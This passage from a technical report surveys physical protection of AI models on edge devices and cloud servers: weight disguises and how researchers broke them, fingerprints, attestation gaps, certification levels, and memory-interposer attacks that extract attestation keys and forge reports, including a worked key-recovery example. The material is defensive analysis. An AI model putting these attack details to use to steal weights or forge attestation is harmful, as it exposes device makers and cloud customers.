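| Weights out of the neurons | 2 and 4 | 2 and 0.5 |
| Final output | 14 + 24 + 1 = 39 | 24 + 14 + 1 = 39 |

Every stored weight except one has changed, but the output is still 39. According to Oesch and colleagues, a 2024 patent application from the chip maker NXP already describes the method, with new random values chosen either periodically or for every inference.

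If the weight in a given position is 3 during one inference and 10 during the next, an attacker's measurements of that position reflect different values, so averaging them blurs the signal.

The protection depends heavily on how often the device changes the weights. An attack that needs 300,000 traces takes less than three hours on a camera that processes 30 images per second, so a device that changes its weights only at start-up gives the attacker plenty of time. The attacker also doesn't need to undo the transformation, because the transformed weights are a working model. Changing the weights for every inference would be far more effective, but the device would have to rewrite the whole model each time. It would also lose the low-overhead integrity protection that comes from writing weights only once, and a hash of the weights would never match its stored value. Oesch and colleagues suggest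 checking the source model and the code that transforms it instead.

Scaling a floating-point number by a power of two is exact, barring overflow, but it changes only the exponent, so an attacker can still measure the digits. Other scaling factors change the digits but introduce rounding errors. Some activation functions don't allow scaling. ReLU6, for example, caps its output at 6, so doubling an input of 4 gives 6 instead of 8.

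The main objection is that reordering and scaling don't really hide the weights. Some systems use the same operations to protect weights that a TEE sends to an untrusted graphics processor, where the attacker can see the disguised weights directly. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this fails for a model fine-tuned from a public one. Doubling a neuron's weights from 3 and 4 to 6 and 8 doesn't change their direction. The attacker can therefore find the neuron's original position by looking for the neuron in the public model that points in almost the same direction.

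A later scheme, ArrowCloak, disguises a model's weight vectors by adding a different multiple of one secret vector to each. Liu and colleagues estimated the secret vector from the disguised weights and removed it. They matched at least 99.92 percent of the weight vectors to their originals without querying the device, and their rebuilt classifiers agreed with the real ones on 94 to 99.5 percent of inputs.

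Changing the disguise often can even help this kind of attacker. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) combined several differently disguised versions of the same weights to separate the model from the disguise. These results rule out using the disguise as a substitute for encryption. They are weaker evidence about attacks that use power measurements, where the attacker sees each version only through heavy noise.

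The transformation also doesn't stop an attacker from copying the model's function, because the device gives exactly the same answers as before. An attacker can train a substitute on those answers just as easily, and the same adversarial examples still work. If the goal is only to make measurements harder to interpret, changing the order of the computation may be a better trade-off. *PermuteV* does this in hardware, with negligible loss of speed and without rewriting any weights.

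### Tracing a leaked copy

If a stolen model turns up in a competitor's product, the maker can use a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies the owner, to help prove where the model came from. The maker can embed the watermark in the weights or train the model to give unusual answers to certain secret inputs. A fingerprint is a watermark that differs from device to device, so it also identifies the device from which the model leaked.

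A practical fingerprint needs far more than the 14 bits that would be enough to number 10,000 devices, because thieves can damage some of the bits by retraining or compressing the model. They can also compare copies. Suppose each device carries 128 random bits, and a thief with ten devices builds a new model by taking each bit from one of the ten at random. The new model matches each of the ten in about 55 percent of its bits and any other device in about 50 percent. With 128-bit fingerprints, more than 1,000 of 10,000 other devices would match at least as well as the ten by chance. Longer fingerprints make such false matches less likely, but they require more changes to the model.

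A thief could also apply the reordering and scaling described above, which would scramble a mark tied to particular positions without affecting accuracy. The owner could presumably undo this by matching the neurons to the original model, much as Liu and colleagues did.

The larger problem is that a fingerprint identifies a device, not a person. A leaked model may be traced only to a camera that somebody stole from a pole two years earlier. Fingerprints are more useful if the maker knows who had each device, as with a few hundred units leased to named companies. They also don't help against a thief who uses the model privately, because the owner never gets a copy to examine.

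### A device that was opened and put back

Suppose a camera goes silent at 2 a.m., comes back at 5 a.m. and passes attestation. What its statement reveals depends on what the attacker did in between:

| What the attacker did | What attestation reveals |
| --- | --- |
| Installed unapproved software | An unknown hash, if secure boot let the software start |
| Left the debug port open | The port's status |
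| Switched the camera off and on | A short running time and a higher start count |
| Copied the storage | Nothing |
| Left a probe on the power supply | Nothing |
| Extracted the attestation key | Nothing, and the attacker can now sign false statements |

Attestation detects changes to software well but theft poorly. The standard format lets a device report whether its debug port has stayed closed since it last started, which exposes an attacker who opened the port and closed it just before the check. But if the attacker restarts the device after closing the port, it can truthfully report that the port has stayed closed.

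The three-hour gap is a better clue than anything in the hashes. A power cut would also cause a gap, so the maker can check whether other cameras on the street went offline at the same time.

Oesch and colleagues also describe attestation as a snapshot. It can show that the approved model was in storage, but not that the device used it for a later inference. An attacker could leave the model alone and alter the program that handles its output, so that the camera detects an intruder but never raises the alarm. A complete check therefore also has to cover the software that runs before and after the model.

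The maker can supplement attestation with canaries, which are test inputs with known answers, like the images that can reveal a faulty accelerator. A camera that answers correctly may still be compromised, since the attacker's software may detect the tests or misbehave only on a trigger that no test contains. Canaries are most useful against a backdoor in an official release, because attestation would accept that release as approved software.

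The maker then has to decide what to do with the camera. It can withhold the next model key until a technician has inspected the seal, which causes little disruption if the camera can keep working with its old model. Cutting off a heart monitor on the same evidence could harm a patient, so Oesch and colleagues want makers to decide in advance what an unverified device may continue to do.

If the attacker has extracted the attestation key, sending the camera new credentials won't help, because the attacker can pass the check that guards them. The maker may notice if the attacker uses the key on a second machine while the camera is still running, since the two devices will report conflicting start counts under one identity. The only sure remedy is to revoke the key and replace the chip.

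## How much physical protection do different markets buy, and why?

A device's price is a poor guide to its physical protection. A card terminal in a café usually has a wire mesh around its electronics and erases its keys when someone opens it, while a street camera that costs several times as much may do neither. Standards bodies have developed scales that make protection easier to compare, but most of them grade the part of a device that holds its keys, not the part that runs its model.

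### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and holds the keys. NIST, the US standards institute, makes it compulsory for modules that federal agencies or their contractors operate. Its physical requirements rise over four levels, which AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024) and an overview by the test laboratory atsec (2019) describe as follows:

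| Level | Physical requirement |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Production-grade parts with an ordinary protective coating |
| 2 | Tamper evidence, and a covering that hides the circuits |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, numbered seals, and sensors on covers and doors that trigger immediate erasure of unprotected secrets |
| 4 | Sensors around the whole enclosure, and protection against fault injection |

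A Level 3 module must also handle abnormal temperatures and voltages. The maker can either build in a reaction to them or show by testing that they do no harm, but Level 4 requires the built-in reaction.

A Level 3 module sounds an alarm if someone lifts its lid, but may not if they cut in through the side. Only Level 4 requires protection against fault injection, so a Level 3 certificate is weak evidence that a device would resist the attacks used on Tesla's computer and the robot arm. A chip maker also can't meet the upper levels alone. AMD, for example, leaves coatings and enclosures to the company that builds the device.

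### Scoring an attack

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, grades a product by the effort it takes to break it. A laboratory gives each attack points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and access to devices it requires. It scores every factor twice, once for identification (working out the attack on a first device) and once for exploitation (repeating it on another device from written instructions). The two scores correspond to F, the cost of the first break, and c, the cost of each further one.

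PSA Certified (2024), a certification scheme for chips, uses the same kind of points and publishes worked examples. Two of them concern a glitch that makes a chip accept unsigned software:

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation if each device has its own secret | Exploitation if all share one secret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Up to a month: 3 | Up to a day: 3 | Up to an hour: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 | Layman: 0 |
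| Knowledge of the chip | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Devices needed | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 2 |
| Subtotal | 11 | 9 | 2 |

The attack scores 11 + 9 = 20 points if the attacker has to glitch every device, and 11 + 2 = 13 if the first glitch reveals a secret that opens them all.

*Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, converts such totals into ratings. A chip whose easiest successful attack scores 16 to 20 points is rated as resisting attackers with "basic" potential. The enhanced-basic rating starts at 21, moderate at 25 and high at 31, and a chip that falls to an attack scoring 15 or less gets no rating. The chip in this example therefore loses its rating if the whole fleet shares one secret, even though the silicon is no easier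 to glitch.

The points are less exact than they look. PSA Certified counts the glitching equipment as specialised, but ENISA lists an electrical glitching workstation as standard, the category for tools that cost up to €10,000. Scoring the equipment as standard takes two points off each phase and lowers the total from 20 to 16.

For whole enclosures, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) adds a factor for the attacker's window of opportunity. An attack that needs at least a week with the device scores 5 exploitation points because someone may notice, but it scores none if the attacker runs no risk of detection. The points can therefore apply to a terminal on a shop counter, but not to a camera that a thief has taken home.

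The smartcard guide also gives credit for revocation. If a card holds only its own keys, and the operator deactivates them within days of a reported loss, an attack that takes a week isn't practical. If the card holds keys for the whole system, an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year.

### What PSA Certified and SESIP test

PSA Certified grades the root of trust of a system-on-chip, according to GlobalPlatform's *About PSA Certified*. Arm created the scheme and gave it to GlobalPlatform, an industry standards body, in September 2025. Level 1 relies on a questionnaire. At the higher levels, a laboratory tries to break the chip, and the chip fails if any attack within the level's limit succeeds. The limits are 15 points at Level 2, 20 at Level 3 and 24 at Level 4.

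| Example attack | Score | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One glitch that exposes a shared secret | 13 | In scope | In scope | In scope |
| One glitch, repeated on each device | 20 | Out | In scope | In scope |
| Tapping the wires to external DRAM | 21 | Out | Out | In scope |
| Two glitches, repeated on each device | 23 | Out | Out | In scope |
| Opening the chip and probing its internal flash | 30 | Out | Out | Out |

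PSA Certified Level 2 mainly covers attacks that spread through software. It excludes physical attacks in the exploitation phase, so a glitch counts only if it produces a result that can be used to attack other devices without glitching them. PSA Certified puts the effort for a whole evaluation, including paperwork, at 25 working days for Level 2 and 35 for Level 3. A single attack that takes a month could use up most of that time, so laboratories may extrapolate from partial tests.

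The external DRAM row matters most for edge AI because the model's weights are stored there while the device runs. A chip can hold a Level 3 certificate even if someone with specialised equipment can read the weights from external DRAM.

SESIP is the more general method behind the higher PSA levels. GlobalPlatform's *Why SESIP?* (2026) explains that SESIP is a European standard with five levels, and that it certifies parts of a platform so that a device maker can reuse the results. SESIP Levels 2 and 3 match PSA Levels 2 and 3. A combined product can't claim a higher level than its weakest part without a specific argument that closes the gap.

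### The certified part is rarely the accelerator

The certificate behind "certified hardware" on a data sheet usually covers only the component that holds the keys, though a buyer may assume it also covers the model. The model normally runs with the ordinary software outside the secure region, and laboratories doing PSA evaluations assume that the attacker already controls that software.

Nvidia's Jetson boards show the split. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *Firmware TPM (fTPM)*, mrorelmy asked about the trusted platform module (TPM) built into the Jetson Orin. A TPM stores keys and signs attestation statements. Nvidia's support staff replied that Orin's version does not comply with FIPS 140-3 and that the company had no near-term plans to change this. For the newer Jetson Thor, Industry EMEA's *Hardware security integration for autonomous physical artificial intelligence systems* describes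 a separate TPM from the chip maker Infineon, with both FIPS and Common Criteria certificates. This TPM can help keep the model's key from altered software, but once the device has the key, the weights go to DRAM and the accelerator, which the TPM's certificates do not cover.

One exception is Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU and AI accelerator that has a FIPS 140-3 certificate at Level 2, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, the consultancy that helped with the process. However, Level 2 requires only tamper evidence and an opaque covering, and the H100 is not an edge chip. Nvidia also has a 2026 Common Criteria certificate for the virtualization software in its car computers, which sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* lists at assurance level EAL4+, but a software certificate doesn't assess the chip it runs on.

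### Consumer devices and cameras

The person who opens a doorbell camera is most likely its owner, a hobbyist, or a second-hand buyer. Almost no laws have specified how well such devices must resist physical tampering. Britain banned universal default passwords in 2024, and the EU added security rules for radio equipment in August 2025, but both mainly address network attacks.

Makers therefore tend to use whatever the SoC already includes, typically secure boot and encrypted storage, and perhaps add a switch under the lid. A mesh is rare because it would add cost to every unit and few customers would notice it.

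The Flock street camera failed in a different way. It encrypted its images but stored the key on the same partition. If the chip has a protected area, keeping the key there adds little or nothing to the cost of each camera, but it takes engineering time, and someone has to decide that the work is worth doing.

### Industrial and medical equipment

Factory controllers and ultrasound machines are kept indoors, around people who are allowed to touch them. The likely attackers are maintenance technicians, disgruntled employees, or competitors who buy one to clone it. Regulators and large customers set the requirements, and they care most that the equipment keeps working.

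IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial security, reflects this priority. From the second of its four security levels upwards, Part 4-2 requires embedded devices to resist and detect tampering. From the third, they must also notify someone. It does not require them to erase their keys. Erasing a controller's keys after a false alarm could stop a production line, whereas sending a technician to check it costs an hour's wages.

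Medical device makers face the same trade-off, with patients at risk. They commonly lock the ports, seal the case, record when it is opened and leave the device running. Many also sell too few units to pay for much testing. A security evaluation costing $200,000 (an invented figure) would add 10 cents to the cost of each of 2 million doorbells but $100 to each of 2,000 ventilators. Reusing a certified chip avoids part of that cost, and GlobalPlatform lists a SESIP profile for connected diabetes devices.

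In 2023, the security company Rapid7 examined second-hand infusion pumps and found that many still held the Wi-Fi credentials of the hospitals that had sold them. This is the best-known physical security failure in hospitals, and it needed no laboratory. A tamper sensor would not have helped, because the hospitals sold the pumps voluntarily, but erasing the credentials before the sale would have been enough.

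### Cars

Carmakers have to defend a car's computer against the car's owner. Some owners want to get features they haven't paid for or switch off the reminders to watch the road. They have the car for years, can work on it in a garage, and can buy a spare computer from a scrap dealer, as the Berlin students did.

Carmakers also face stricter rules than camera makers. UN Regulation 155 requires them to show type-approval authorities that they manage cybersecurity risks over the vehicle's life, and the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes how. The carmaker lists the threats, estimates how feasible and harmful each one is, and chooses protection to match. GlobalPlatform says the carmaker can't delegate responsibility for the whole vehicle to its suppliers. But the rules don't require any component to be certified or to meet a fixed level of resistance to physical attack, so two carmakers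 could analyse the same risk and choose different levels of protection.

The usual result is secure boot plus a small security module that holds the keys. The main computer in Tesla's Autopilot used this design when the students glitched it in 2023. Their attack is close to the PSA example in which each device has its own secret. That example scores 20 points, or 16 with standard equipment, and the students' €600 tool is well under ENISA's price limit for standard equipment. On either score, a Level 2 evaluation would not have covered the attack, but a Level 3 evaluation would have. The case shows what one generation of hardware could withstand, but the scoring method still applies to the next.

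Long service life makes the problem harder, because a SESIP certificate is valid for only five years. A chip in a car that stays on the road for 15 years would need two renewals, probably after its maker had moved on to newer products. GlobalPlatform, which runs the scheme and wants carmakers to adopt it, admits that they have barely begun to do so. It is still developing profiles for vehicle control units and camera sensors. The number of cars also makes attacks more worthwhile, since a secret shared by a whole model range is worth attacking for a long time. *Assessing Security Levels & Functional Interoperability* (Mao, 2025) cites a projection of more than 327 million connected vehicles by 2027.

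A lorry's tachograph records how long the driver has been at the wheel. A haulier may gain by falsifying that record, so the state has a direct interest in protecting the device from its owner. EU law requires tachographs to have a security certificate, and ENISA's guide to scoring attacks on enclosures has an annex for them. The lorry's driver-assistance computer can do far more harm, but no comparable rule requires it to resist physical attack.

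### Payment terminals

Organised criminals attack card terminals for money, often by swapping a shop's terminal for one they have modified. In response, the card networks require terminals to meet PCI PTS, a standard for devices that accept PINs. This is a condition of doing business with the networks, not a law. A terminal must detect penetration, stop working and immediately erase its secrets. Makers use meshes and switches to detect tampering, and a battery to keep these sensors running when the terminal is unplugged.

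PCI PTS also uses attack points. Version 5 required at least 26 points for penetrating the terminal to reach sensitive data, with at least 13 of them for exploitation, and 35 points for extracting the keys that protect PINs. The separate minimum for exploitation is sensible. Without it, a terminal could pass even if an attack on it scored 24 points for identification and only 2 for exploitation, and anyone could repeat that attack with little effort on every terminal of that model.

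The payment industry buys this protection because its members are liable for fraud. Banks can count the fraudulent purchases made with stolen card data, and contracts determine whether a bank, a merchant or a payment processor covers them. The companies that write the standard therefore answer to members who lose money when terminals fail. Accidental erasure is also tolerable, because a shop whose terminal erases itself after a hard knock needs a replacement, but nobody gets hurt.

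A mesh protects only what it encloses. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, University of Cambridge, 2008) describes two widely used terminals that had passed evaluation. Both protected their keys, but the wire carrying data between the customer's card and the terminal ran outside the protected area. The researchers could tap it with a paper clip or a needle and record card details and PINs without triggering a sensor. A designer of an AI camera could make the same mistake by wrapping the SoC in a mesh and leaving the cable from the image sensor outside.

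### Defence

Military designers expect a foreign state to take their equipment apart. A US Department of Defense directive makes anti-tamper protection part of the engineering of any programme with critical technology. The protection aims to delay reverse engineering long enough to hinder countermeasures, copying and unauthorised changes. The directive also covers equipment for export, so the customer who bought a weapon is a potential attacker, much like the owner of a car.

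Most details of defence anti-tamper protection are secret. Public descriptions mention coatings, potting, sensor-filled enclosures, encrypted memory and erasure. AMD defines anti-tamper as protecting its customers' intellectual property from cloning and reverse engineering. Its 2025 security meetings in the United States included classified days. Defence is one of the markets for AMD's Versal TR, the chip with a second die over its back.

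Requiring protection doesn't guarantee that it will be good. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, examined the policy in 2004 and found that programme managers disagreed about which technologies were critical. They also treated anti-tamper as an extra that raised costs and delayed schedules, especially when work on it started late. One programme was waiting for separate funding before attempting it.

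In April 2001, a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on the island of Hainan. The crew tried to destroy the equipment and data on board by hand and didn't finish, whereas an automatic response would have taken seconds.

### Low-cost drones

An enemy can examine captured attack drones in a laboratory, as it can other weapons, but drone makers have much less to spend on each unit. Suppose a force buys 1,000 drones at $1,000 each, and a tamper-responding enclosure adds $300 per drone (invented figures). The enclosures would cost $300,000, enough to buy 300 more drones without them. The enclosure also adds weight, which shortens the flight or reduces the payload.

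The case for physical protection weakens further when many drones carry the same model, because one successful attack exposes it. If the enemy captures 200 drones and tries once to read the model from each, an enclosure that defeats 99.9 percent of attempts still leaves an 18 percent chance that at least one succeeds.

Cost does not justify leaving the modules in the Zaporizhzhia drones unencrypted, because Jetson boards support disk encryption without extra hardware. An operator could also give each drone its own keys, load them shortly before launch and erase them after a crash. This would protect codes and credentials even if the model eventually leaked, and the keys would soon be out of date anyway.

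### The markets side by side

| Market | Usual attacker | Who sets the level | Typical protection | Known failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer devices and cameras | Owner, hobbyist, second-hand buyer | The maker | Secure boot, encrypted storage | Key beside the encrypted images in a Flock camera |
| Industrial and medical | Technician, insider, cloner | Regulators and large customers | Locked ports, seals, alarms without erasure | Hospital credentials in resold pumps |
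| Cars | Owner, researcher, thief | Carmaker, under type approval | Secure boot, security module | Glitch on Tesla's Autopilot computer |
| Payment terminals | Organised criminals | Card networks | Mesh, switches, automatic erasure | Unprotected card wire in 2008 |
| Defence | State laboratory | Military programme | Coatings, sensors, erasure | Unfinished destruction aboard the EP-3 |
| Low-cost drones | Enemy engineers | The unit price | Often very little | Unencrypted modules in Ukraine |

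Value at risk explains part of the pattern, but who bears the loss probably explains more. A buyer comes out ahead if protecting a device costs less than

P × E × B

where P is the chance that someone attacks it during its service life, E is the share of attacks that the protection stops, and B is the loss that the buyer would bear. Take a camera and a terminal that differ only in B (the figures are again invented):

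| | Street camera | Payment terminal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of attack, P | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Attacks stopped, E | 95% | 95% |
| Total loss from an attack | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Share the buyer bears | 5% | 100% |
| Worth spending per device | $1.90 | $38 |

The camera's buyer would rationally refuse to pay $10 for a mesh that saves society $38, because most of the loss it prevents would fall on the people in the footage.

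A longer service life raises P and also gives protection time to weaken, which isn't a problem for a drone that flies once. PSA Certified expects attack equipment to become cheaper and more common over time. Bespoke equipment adds 11 points to an attack's score over the two phases, while standard equipment adds only 3. If the tools for a 25-point attack went from bespoke to standard over a car's lifetime, the attack's score would fall to 17, and the chip's rating would drop from moderate to basic even though the chip itself hadn't changed.

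### What the Cyber Resilience Act changes

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the broadest attempt so far to set a minimum level of protection by law. It covers nearly all products with digital components on the EU market, and most of its obligations apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents.

The act has no equivalent of a FIPS level and doesn't require a mesh or a tamper sensor. A product must "limit attack surfaces, including external interfaces" where the maker's risk assessment makes this relevant. An open debug port on a street camera would be hard to justify under that requirement. Makers must also keep stored data confidential, for example by encrypting it, and protect the integrity of data and programs.

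Much depends on the risk assessment, which must consider the operational environment, the assets at stake and how long the product will be in use. A camera maker that sells units for unattended poles would find it difficult to argue that nobody will ever open one. For most cameras, it could still reasonably decide that unique keys and a closed port are enough.

The act applies closer scrutiny to some parts, classing tamper-resistant processors as important products, and smartcards, secure elements (small chips built to hold keys) and devices with security boxes as critical ones. The strictest physical requirement again falls on the chip that holds the key. iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026), a draft standard, calls for resistance to attackers of moderate or high potential.

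Cars and medical devices have their own EU legislation and are largely exempt from the act, as are products made exclusively for defence. The act will therefore matter most for cameras, industrial equipment and household devices, where physical requirements have been weakest. Its fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover also shift some of the loss from the public to the maker, which raises B in the formula above.

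### Are these levels rational?

AMD states the usual view that any system can be compromised with enough time and money, so security depends on how much a customer wants to invest in managing the risk. On this view, doorbells have weak protection and cheap drones have weak enclosures because anything stronger would waste money. The order of the markets in the table supports this, since payment terminals and weapons, where a breach would do the most damage, have the best protection.

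The rival view is that buyers can't see how much security they are paying for. A city council comparing two cameras can judge the picture and the price, but it can't tell whether the key is stored in a fuse or in a file. A maker that spends more on security has to charge more for a product that looks the same, so it loses the sale. Economists call this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, in which sellers of good cars withdraw because buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones.

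Defences that cost almost nothing per unit can help test these explanations. If makers were simply weighing costs against risks, they would skip meshes on cheap devices but nearly always close debug ports and keep keys away from the data they protect. Flock did neither on its cameras, and the drones lacked encryption, a comparable defence. A company that sells tens of thousands of cameras can't plausibly have saved much by leaving a key on the partition it was meant to protect. This favours the rival view, though only a few cases are public and well-protected cameras don't make the news.

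Certificates ought to help buyers who can't judge physical security themselves, but GlobalPlatform counts only about 300 under PSA Certified, from just over 100 companies, and those grade chips rather than finished cameras. Certificates are also less reliable because makers generally choose and pay the laboratory, and the terminals that the Cambridge researchers tapped had passed evaluation.

Shopkeepers know no more about anti-tamper meshes than city councils do, but they get well-protected payment terminals because the card networks judge security for them and can refuse to connect a terminal that fails. Defence buyers have excellent information, but the programme managers in the 2004 audit still put off anti-tamper work because its cost came out of their own budgets and any loss from tampering would not. Protection therefore requires a buyer, insurer or regulator that both understands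 the product and bears the loss when it fails.

The ranking of markets by level of protection therefore seems roughly rational, but the lowest levels seem too low. The evidence that they are too low concerns cheap measures, such as unique keys, closed ports and encryption with the key in the chip. It doesn't show that street cameras need an enclosure like a payment terminal's. A council can demand the cheap measures without understanding the scoring, by asking the maker in the contract whether a secret from one camera gives access to another and who pays if it does.

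## Why do cloud providers, whose buildings are guarded, also benefit from physical protection?

A large cloud provider's servers generally need far less physical protection against burglars than a camera on a pole does, because the data hall easily meets the timing condition for guards and barriers. But many providers also sell confidential computing, a service meant to keep a customer's data secret from the provider itself. Guards can't support that promise because they work for the provider, which the customer has chosen not to trust.

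### What confidential computing promises

A cloud server divides its capacity among virtual machines (VMs), each of which behaves like a separate computer. A program called the hypervisor runs them, and whoever controls it can normally read everything in their memory, including the weights of a customer's model. Encrypting the model in storage and on the network doesn't prevent this. Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a server needs the unencrypted data to do anything useful with it.

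Confidential computing puts the whole VM inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP, while Intel's older SGX protects a single program. A company that runs a private model on rented hardware can withhold the model key until the VM passes attestation, as a maker can with a street camera. The processor measures the VM's software at start-up and signs a report of the measurement with a key that the chip maker has certified. Once the VM receives the model key, it decrypts the weights into memory that the hypervisor can't read. The provider is the potential attacker here because it has physical access to the hardware, as a thief does to a stolen camera. Schneier describes the arrangement as a separation of roles, in which the provider runs the chip, a company such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data.

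A technician with a valid badge who opens a server to replace a memory module doesn't set off an alarm. T_detect is therefore infinite, and the timing condition fails however quickly the guards respond.

### Who gets past the guards

Insiders have the easiest route to the hardware, because data centres constantly need people to swap failed parts. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists technicians, system administrators and contractors with access to the racks as possible attackers. The attack it describes needs one short visit to install a small circuit board, and the rest is done in software.

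An attacker in the supply chain can modify a memory module before delivery, and the provider's own staff will bring it into the guarded building and install it, so the attacker doesn't have to enter.

A government can also order the provider to give it access to its servers. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers worked on two of the attacks described below, mentions large-scale state surveillance alongside maintenance staff as a way to reach a server. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, puts the number of US national security letters in 2023 at more than 11,000. These letters demand subscriber and billing records and usually forbid the recipient to tell the customer. They don't cover the contents of a customer's files, so the post overstates their reach when it suggests that such a letter would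 yield nearly everything. US authorities can obtain contents under other legal powers, though, and those can also come with secrecy orders.

Hardware eventually leaves the building. The large providers destroy old storage drives, but some companies are less careful. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Morgan Stanley's wealth-management business $35 million after a moving company hired to clear out its data centres resold drives that still held customers' details. A discarded processor is a less obvious problem because it holds no customer data once the power is off. But it can still sign attestation reports, and its next owner has unlimited time to extract the signing key.

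Some providers don't control the building because they rent space in a shared data centre. The landlord's staff and other tenants' technicians use the same corridors, and a locked cage may be all that separates one company's servers from another's.

To cut delay, a provider may put servers at small sites even closer to the edge, such as the foot of a mobile phone mast or the back room of a shop. Amazon installs racks called Outposts in customers' own buildings and makes the customer responsible for their physical security. Its designers evidently didn't rely on a perimeter to protect the data there. Each rack has a removable device holding a key needed to decrypt the storage, so destroying the device makes the data unreadable.

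### Four attacks on the memory wires

Server memory comes in modules that plug into slots, which makes it much easier to tap than the soldered chips on a Jetson board. Four attacks published in 2025 and 2026 used an interposer, a circuit board fitted between the module and its slot. The attacker must also control the server's software, which a rogue provider already does.

| Attack | Made public | Memory | Cost of equipment | Systems attacked |
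| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 | Under $50 | SGX, SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | About $1,000 | SGX |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 in parts | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |

(DDR5 is the newer memory standard, which current servers use.)

Battering RAM uses an interposer board that behaves normally while the server starts and checks its memory. Later, the attacker flips a switch and the board silently redirects protected addresses to a location the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). The attacker can then corrupt encrypted data or restore old data. On Intel's chips, the researchers could read and write SGX-protected memory at will.

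**WireTap** only observes traffic on the memory bus. Server processors encrypt memory with AES-XTS or a similar scheme, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who knows which values a program might write can build a dictionary from ciphertexts to values and look up the ciphertexts they observe.

A short example shows how this exposes a signing key. To sign something, many programs split the secret key into short pieces and, for each piece, fetch a matching entry from a table. The table isn't secret, so an attacker can learn the ciphertext of every entry. Let there be four entries (the values are invented):

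| Piece of the key | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ciphertext on the wires | 9F | 3C | A1 | 77 |

If the attacker sees A1, 3C, 3C and 77 during one signature, the key is 10010111. They have read it without breaking the cipher.

WireTap recovered the key that an SGX machine uses to sign its attestation reports. Extraction took under 45 minutes, according to the Ritual employee's post. The researchers demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks that accept any computer with a valid report. One network's test version sent their fake machine the network's shared secret. The setup cost about $1,000, including the logic analyser that records the signals (The Hacker News, 2025).

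In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to DDR5. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000, which they call vastly overestimated. They built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand equipment. It could monitor only one of at least 16 memory channels, so they altered the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel. One signature was enough to reveal the attestation key of a machine that passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. Published accounts of the time needed range from three to about 15 minutes.

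They also extracted signing keys from a VM on AMD's Zen 5 server chips with ciphertext hiding turned on. This feature stops the hypervisor from reading a VM's encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop someone from reading that data off the wires.

For anyone renting hardware for AI, the most worrying result is that the researchers bypassed Nvidia's protected mode without reaching the GPU's memory. In a data-centre GPU, that memory sits inside the chip's package, out of reach of an interposer between a module and its slot. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that the protected mode relies on a confidential VM on the main processor to attest to the rest of the system. The researchers forged the main processor's reports, which let them present a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran a chat program for a language model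 with no protection, though its users would have seen every check pass.

DDRop exploits the lack of freshness checks. Its interposer makes the memory module discard a write without the processor detecting it, so the old contents remain and still decrypt correctly. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first active interposer attack on DDR5. The interposer runs at the memory's full speed, whereas TEE.fail had to slow the memory down, which an alert operator might notice. The $159 is the cost of parts per system when building ten, and excludes assembly and, more importantly, research.

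On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues gained control of a server's whole memory by dropping writes to it. When Intel's firmware sets up a new page table, which lists the parts of memory a VM may use, it first fills the table with empty entries. The researchers dropped those writes, so the table kept entries they had prepared, and a VM under their control could then reach any address in the server.

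They used this in two ways. First, they switched a victim's VM into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read its memory. Each attempt has a 50 percent chance of working, so five attempts would succeed about 97 percent of the time. They then restored the original data, and the victim's attestation looked normal. Second, they started their own VM with a backdoor and overwrote its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate program. The processor then signed a valid report that identified the backdoored VM as the legitimate program.

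### One forged report can hurt customers elsewhere

A customer checking an attestation report verifies that the signature leads back to Intel or AMD and that the measurements match the expected software. Neither check covers custody, which the Ritual employee's post defines as who physically controls the machine and whether they protect it from tampering. Google publishes the firmware that its confidential VMs use, and according to the post, anyone can run it on a server in a basement and get a report that looks just like one from a Google data centre.

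An attacker doesn't have to get into a guarded building. They can buy a server with the right processor, extract its attestation key at home and sign reports for any computer. This is a worse form of the shared-secret problem in a camera fleet. The first break costs about $1,000 in equipment plus some skilled work, every later forgery is nearly free, and the affected machines include those of companies the attacker has no connection with.

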